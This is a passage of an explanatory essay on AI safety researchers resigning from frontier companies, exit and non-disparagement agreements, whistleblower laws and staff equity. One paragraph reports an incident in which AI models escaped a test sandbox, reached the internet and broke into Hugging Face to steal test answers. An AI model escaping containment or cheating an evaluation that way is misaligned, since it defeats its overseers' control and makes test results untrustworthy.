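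Sharma's letter was much vaguer. Tech Brew (2026) reported that it ran to two pages with footnotes and cited "interconnected crises" beyond AI. Sharma wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but identified no decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Press coverage made the letter sound more specific than it was. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, overstated his role, which was head of one research team, and the article repeated commentators' guesses that Anthropic had compromised on safety.

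Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction. If Hinton is right about the odds, catastrophe will probably not happen, so a good outcome would not refute him. Estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, who has left the UK AI Security Institute, sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI will cause extinction, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Hinton's figure covers catastrophe more broadly, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

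Adler's statement about alignment is easier to test, because a company with a solution could publish it and let others try to break it, but no company has done so.

### Complaints about a company

Leike criticized OpenAI itself. In a post that Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

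Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could have checked this claim, because in 2023 the company had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI broke up the team the month he left.

Kokotajlo, who was willing to forfeit his equity to speak freely, had resigned a few weeks earlier. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. His complaint was harder to check than Leike's because it was a prediction about circumstances that had not yet arisen.

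Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, not over extinction risk, and explained her reasons in the New York Times. Users had told the chatbot things about their health, relationships and money that they might never have typed into a search engine, and she feared that OpenAI would follow Facebook's path. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports the company's pledges to label advertisements clearly and to keep private conversations from advertisers. Only an audit could show whether OpenAI keeps the second pledge, though anyone can check the labels. Meyer's article on Brundage also covers another former OpenAI researcher, who alleged that the company had broken copyright law in training its models, which is the kind of complaint that can go to court.

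Robinson had more public evidence to support him than any of the other leavers. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and he published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems, then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more powerful. He wants frontier companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error, and he doubts that new laws alone would achieve this. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

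Robinson's main example was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. During a test of their hacking skills, its models broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. METR later published an investigation. The facts do not depend on Robinson's word, though people can disagree about whether the incident shows a broken culture. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, its source for the story, reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's departure.

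### A letter from people who stayed

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. The first published versions had fewer than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August.

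In Hirschman's terms this was voice without exit, and the signatories gave up little by signing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its new recruit Dean Ball. The signatories asked a government to act and demanded nothing of their employers. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown either. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

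Some signatories went much further in personal comments than the agreed text did. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might become urgent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the text played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought its vagueness was deliberate and sensible, since it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signatory believes about extinction.

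Mowshowitz also reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind unit. These figures are a poor guide to how common the concern is among researchers, because the headcounts are rough and include many people who do no research, and those who did not sign may not have seen the letter.

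### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text before further training turns it into a usable product. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so Coxon was not on the safety staff. Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He was better placed to see how fast models were improving and to hear what colleagues said in private than to judge Anthropic's safety decisions.

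*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post, which partly reports what other people think. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Colleagues could confirm or deny this, and two senior ones soon responded.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking for himself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks added that researchers have no reliable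 way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Hubinger's statement was narrower than Coxon's. His ten-year period runs to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of this decade. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also said the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might emerge once AI systems began building their own successors.

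Both men lead safety teams, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose that work, so their agreement does not show what the average employee thinks. But the fear extends beyond these companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of staff at frontier AI companies shared his views. But he argued that people at these companies, above all at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Being right early about AI's progress does not make them right about what comes next. Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow any attempt at self-improvement.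 Hubinger's and Marks's support is still good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but Lambert's objection makes it weaker evidence of the danger, because colleagues who share an outlook could also share its mistakes.

Coxon's other main claim was that "neither company is acting responsibly." In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because no one else would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His charge, then, was that joining such a race is irresponsible in itself. Inside knowledge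 helps little in judging that charge because the race is public.

Hubinger disagreed with this part. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The company told City AM that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and said it would support a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

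Joe Benton, who had reported to Hubinger at Anthropic, left about ten days before Coxon's post. The post prompted him to explain his departure sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he agreed that the companies were imposing an unprecedented risk on society, and thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's. His demands were more concrete than Coxon's. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether their safety policies are adequate. He chose METR because he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building.

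### What followed, and what caused it

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. The reach was partly planned. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects he also asked advocacy groups to spread the word. Kokotajlo's interview on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out the same day. Lambert sees this as ordinary media work and thinks its success surprised everyone, including Coxon.

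Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei published a plan for more cautious development on 12 September. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) reported that AI company leaders met Trump at the end of the month and signed a non-binding safety pledge.

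Not all of this was due to one resignation. The break-in at Hugging Face had already changed the companies' position. In July Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and he later told a podcast that the world might "have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Amodei signed the employees' letter, also in July. OpenAI cancelled a new model in September because testing had revealed safety problems. It also had to warn more than 100 institutions about its agents' behaviour. Coxon himself wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more realistic.

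Public protest had separate causes too. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in American polls in February and March 2026, and many people worried about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg cites a tally of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Leike had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, before any such movement existed, and reached a far smaller audience. The comparison suggests that timing explains much of the difference in reach, though Coxon also made a starker claim and serving staff backed him up.

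The statements from Cruz, Sanders and Jones are the clearest effects of the resignation, because all three were responding to the row it started. None of the statements changed the law. Coxon may also have sped up Amodei's plan and the White House pledge, but the hacking incidents alone had given companies and governments enough reason to act.

### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon ended his post by asking other researchers whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions. A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, went further in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). For years, he writes, he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he asks frontier staff to consider whether they are doing the same. He thinks the companies'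 safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. People who leave could join LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded that is trying to build safe AI and needs staff.

Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They also speak with more authority. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence carried weight because he runs the work that would produce one. Benton reports that his former colleagues have another argument for staying, which is that they fear less conscientious people would replace them.

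These arguments assume that people who stay will use their position. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Managers can largely ignore staff who neither complain nor threaten to leave.

Whether departures reduce risk depends partly on what safety work inside the companies does. A wave of departures would make models more dangerous if that work prevents failures that would otherwise happen, but could slow the race if it mainly helps companies release products sooner. It probably does both, and nobody has measured the balance. The effect also depends on who leaves. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who was making its models more capable, and its safety teams were no weaker. If Hubinger left, the company would lose a safety researcher and an internal critic,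 and might not replace him with anyone as outspoken. Bengio's advice therefore suits people in Coxon's position better than people in Hubinger's. Moving to an evaluator, as Benton did, keeps a safety researcher's skills in use, but an evaluator can examine only what the companies allow it to see.

### How many safety staff leave

No frontier company publishes a turnover rate for its safety staff, and the available figures are poor substitutes. In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that resignations had decimated the researchers at OpenAI who worked on the dangers of AGI. In addition to Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) listed eight who had left, including Schulman and Collin Burns. In February 2026 Tech Brew counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week. Calculating a turnover rate would also require the number of safety staff at the start of the period.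 The rate would be evidence of a problem only if it were higher than the rate for other researchers, whom rival companies are also eager to hire.

Robinson said that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This isn't evidence of high turnover, because the company grew so fast that it would have been true even if nobody had ever left. OpenAI had only a few hundred staff when he joined in 2023, and by July 2026 about 10,500 people on LinkedIn named it as their employer.

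Famous resignations are an especially bad measure of what staff think, because reporters mostly cover people who are senior, critical and willing to talk. They rarely write about a safety researcher who leaves for better pay or a shorter commute, or about one who stays for ten years. Leavers who stay silent aren't necessarily content either, because some have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise their former employer.

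## Contracts and laws that limit what leavers can say

A confidentiality agreement protects information, such as the details of how a company trains its models, whereas a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Nearly every technology company has confidentiality agreements with its staff, and few people object to them. Non-disparagement agreements became a scandal in May 2024, when a reporter revealed that OpenAI had been enforcing them by threatening to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned.

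### How an exit agreement silences a leaver

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", over several years. Former employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only in a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises and runs under its own rules. A company can pressure leavers by threatening to cancel their equity or exclude them from these sales, even though people tend to think of vested equity as already theirs.

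Suppose a researcher resigns with vested equity worth $1 million. The company tells her by letter that to keep the equity, she must sign a release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days. The release also bars her from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement exists. If she refuses, she may lose the equity or never be able to sell it. If she signs and a journalist later asks what she thought of the company's safety work, she can't criticise it or explain why she won't answer.

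Companies normally pay for this kind of promise, for example with severance that the leaver would not otherwise receive. OpenAI offered its leavers only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The promise of secrecy also misleads the public. If people knew that a leaver had agreed not to criticise her former employer, they would read nothing into her silence. Because she can't tell them, they may assume she has no complaints.

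### The OpenAI case

Kelsey Piper of Vox first reported in mid-May 2024 on an agreement she had seen for departing OpenAI employees. According to the passage Futurism quoted, it banned them for life from criticizing the company and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left in April. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million. His refusal left him free to say publicly that he had given up money to keep his right to criticise, while colleagues who had signed could not publicly discuss even the choice they had faced.

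Sam Altman responded within a day of Piper's first article, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. That may well be true, but the threat could have worked without being carried out, since the company had no reason to cancel the equity of people who signed and kept quiet. Altman also said that he had not known about the provision and should have. He invited worried former employees to contact him, which required them to identify themselves to the company they were worried about. Mowshowitz described this invitation as the only fix on offer at that point.

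Vox published leaked documents the following Wednesday. They included incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Gizmodo reported that the documents also showed a pattern of high-pressure tactics to get leavers to sign. According to an extract posted by the blogger Hasnain, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

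A chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew of these practices. Some former employees think he did. Twelve of them submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025, and one, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement (Fortune, 2025). Markov had an interest of his own because he had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but the leaked documents are evidence independent of his testimony.

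The day after the documents appeared, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing people from the non-disparagement promises they had already made, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Such mutual agreements are usually negotiated individually, so they probably cover some of the most senior leavers, who know the most.

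In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up SEC rewards for informants. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, and the complaint asked for a fine for every unlawful agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The complaint raised a more serious legal issue than the ban on criticism, because a company may often pay people not to criticise it but may not pay them to keep information from a regulator.

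### Anthropic's agreements, and the terms today

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also admitted in July 2024 that his company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He was replying to former employees who had raised the matter on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's leavers therefore had less to lose than OpenAI's, because refusing to sign meant giving up severance pay rather than equity they had already earned. But in both cases the public could not tell which leavers were free to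 talk.

In October 2024 Anthropic wrote a version of this promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Any non-disparagement clause Anthropic offers must allow the signatory to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI has kept the position it announced in May 2024. Google DeepMind's exit terms have had much less public scrutiny.

New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of the three companies in October 2026. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that summarised the interviews, mentions the exit terms of only one of them, Kokotajlo, and those date from 2024. The magazine noted that he had kept his equity in the end. Recent departures fit the companies' promises. Jacob Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, Axios reported, when he told millions of people that it was acting irresponsibly. He has not said that the company threatened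 to take the equity away. This is only modest evidence, because someone who had signed a secret agreement would be less likely to speak. The promises are also company policy, which a company can change, and they do not stop it from negotiating different terms with an individual.

### Criticism and confidential information

Leavers who are free to criticise a former employer must still keep its trade secrets. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and unreleased test results can qualify, but an opinion about the company's priorities cannot.

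Most of the well-known resignation statements contained criticism and few secrets. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had not revealed any non-public information about their practices. Krietzberg meant this as a criticism, but Anthropic could have sued Coxon if he had published the internal forecasts or training plans that frightened him. He could safely say that the race was reckless. Confidentiality therefore pushes leavers towards general statements, which critics then complain are too general to check.

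Under one exception in federal law, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The exception does not cover disclosures to journalists or evaluators, and it is of little use to someone worried about a practice that is dangerous but legal.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

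A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 was about where this boundary lies. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the summary by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. In a statement that day, published in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

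Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's independent investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons Korbak and Wang say they were given. Korbak says the company told him verbally, without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access.

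Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers said that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

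On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. In it they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They also wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment.

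Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of information. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it meant or who received it, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a leak or whether the stated reasons were a pretext, as Balesni claims. Wang could have broken a rule about email that the company would have overlooked in someone else. The memo does not settle the matter, because a company can agree with people's recommendations and still dislike how they pursued them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, but it could give those details to the people concerned, and Korbak says it put nothing in writing.

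OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks. The Decoder reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo about weak security. In his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

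Exit agreements did not silence the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, who were publicly criticising the company within about a week. Their former colleagues are more likely to keep quiet. The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak", and staff who cannot tell what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid being dismissed too. That could discourage them from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had a good reason for every dismissal.

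### The Right to Warn letter

Two years earlier, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had called for protection for insiders who take concerns to outside experts. It appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat on equity. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Burga (2024) was among the first to report it, in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, and VentureBeat printed the full text.

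Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they said, because these focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

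They asked the companies to make four commitments:

- They would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let current and former employees raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
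- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand was the most contentious because it would sometimes let an employee decide that the public's need to know outweighs a company's secrets. An employee who judged this wrongly could reveal valuable methods to a competitor or a hostile government. The letter tried to limit this danger by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely conceded the first demand, but no frontier company has fully accepted the last.

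### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws apply regardless of a company's goodwill. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In the US Congress, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the House of Representatives has a companion version. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

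| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
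| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities; the public under certain conditions | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers |
| Does a lawful but dangerous practice count? | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Usually not | Yes |

SB 53 comes closest to answering the complaint about lawful dangers, but its threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Neither mass unemployment nor Zoë Hitzig's worries about advertising in ChatGPT would qualify. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give them monthly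 updates on their reports.

SB 53 also covers a narrow group of people. David Robinson would probably have qualified because he wrote safety reports, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. Contractors and former employees do not appear in the law's definition of a covered employee. The law does not protect statements to journalists, the public or evaluators such as METR. If the three researchers could show that concerns they had raised with managers contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

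The EU rules are better for leavers because they cover people whose employment has ended. They also protect whistleblowers who go public when the authorities have failed to act in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. However, the rules only protect the reporting of breaches. This may exclude less than it seems to, since the AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that ignores one may be breaking the law. It is far from clear how these rules would help an employee whose American employer dismissed her in San Francisco.

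The federal bill would apply nationwide and cover more people and a wider range of dangers than SB 53. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect someone who took confidential information to the press.

All three would override an exit agreement that forbade a protected disclosure, but none gives leavers a general right to criticise. SB 53, for example, would allow a contract that barred a former employee from writing a critical newspaper article but let her report dangers to California's attorney general. Leavers who want to criticise a company publicly still rely mainly on the promises the companies made in 2024.

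### What a leaver's silence means

Suppose 100 people leave a company and 30 of them have serious concerns about safety. If exit agreements silence 80 per cent of those 30, or 24 people, the public hears from the other six.

Six leavers voiced serious concerns, but 24 of the 94 who stayed silent, or about 26 per cent, have them too. Before anyone spoke, the chance that a randomly chosen leaver had such concerns was 30 per cent. Learning that a particular person has stayed silent lowers that chance only to 26 per cent, so their silence offers almost no reassurance.

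Outsiders do not know the figure of 30, however, and the six critics can't reveal it. The public would also have heard six critics if only six leavers had been worried and no agreement had silenced anyone, or if 60 had been worried and agreements had silenced 90 per cent of them. In the second case, 54 of the 94 silent leavers would have had serious concerns. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider has to know how many leavers signed agreements and what they signed, which the secrecy clauses concealed.

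In the example, 70 of the 94 silent leavers have no serious concerns, so someone who assumed that a silent leaver was hiding something would be wrong about three times out of four. OpenAI's release of its former staff in May 2024 was a rough test of how much the contracts had stopped people from saying. Some spoke up afterwards, but most did not. Many probably had no complaint. Others may have stayed quiet for reasons the release did not affect, such as friendships, a dislike of publicity, or the hope of another job in the industry.

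## The financial interests of those who warn and those who reassure

When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early staff own far more than recent recruits. The seven founders may account for much of the total. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued 80 per cent of their equity at $112 billion at the offering price, which puts their full stake at $140 billion. If the $232 billion includes that stake, the other employees hold about $17 million each on average.

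### Company staff

Researchers paid in salary and equity have a reason to keep their jobs and to want the company's value to rise. In 2025 Anthropic advertised alignment research posts at more than $300,000 a year, but a rival would pay about as much, so equity matters more than salary to long-serving staff. Both interests usually favour playing down the danger, because a finding that delays a model can irritate managers and lower the share price. But an accident could wipe out much of the company's value, so an employee who expects to hold her shares for years also has a reason to want the tests done properly.

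How long this interest lasts depends on when she can sell. Lock-up agreements bar insiders from selling for a set time after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column based on the prospectus, reports that insiders other than the founders, including current and former staff, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches can be sold from mid-December, and another 1.7 billion shares soon after the annual results. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, Pollard reports, so even someone who wanted to end her conflict of interest would have to wait.

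Anthropic's share price has swung widely. Shares that it sold at $83 opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. A 5 per cent fall costs someone with $17 million of stock $850,000. One researcher's warning is unlikely to move the price of a trillion-dollar company that far, so she probably risks more through her career than through her shares. She may also come to believe whatever suits her interests, without calculating what she could lose. Equity gives Google DeepMind staff a weaker incentive, because they receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which they can sell on the open market and whose value still depends heavily on advertising.

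Some staff speak or act against these interests. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction two months before their employer's listing. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political donations differed from their boss's and aligned with Anthropic's. Such cases show that equity does not dictate people's opinions, but not how often it sways them, because there is no record of employees who talk themselves out of a worry.

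A listing also affects what the company tells investors. American shareholders can sue over risks that a company hid from them, which encourages companies to list many dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company selling shares wants to look like a sound business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) found only brief references to existential risk and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

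Anthropic has tried to give some control to people without a financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. The founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees, the people with the most equity, can together overrule the trust.

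### People who have left

Employees who leave an AI company usually keep the shares they have earned. Those who criticise the company while owning shares lose money if the criticism lowers its value, which makes their criticism more credible. Owning shares also gives other former employees a reason to keep quiet. Someone who has joined a competitor has a financial reason to criticise, because a scandal at the old employer may help the new one.

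Many people who leave AI companies go on to jobs that depend on donors. Joe Benton, Steven Adler and Miles Brundage all moved to organisations that exist to check on AI companies, and these would struggle to raise money if the public decided that AI companies were harmless. Some donors come from the industry itself. The early backers of AVERI, Brundage's institute, included Coefficient Giving and some current and former employees of frontier companies. But nonprofit salaries are far below what the people who left could earn at a frontier company, so anyone who wanted to maximise their income would have stayed, or moved to a rival and said nothing.

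The value of a reputation is harder to estimate. A well-known resignation brings interviews, invitations and sometimes a book contract, and the person who resigned would be embarrassed to say a year later that the danger was smaller than it had looked. Some people do change their minds in public. Daniel Kokotajlo became famous for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over most research within a few years, and in late 2025 he said that his estimate had moved to around 2030. Such corrections are easier to see and harder to avoid with dated forecasts than with general warnings.

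### Investors and officials

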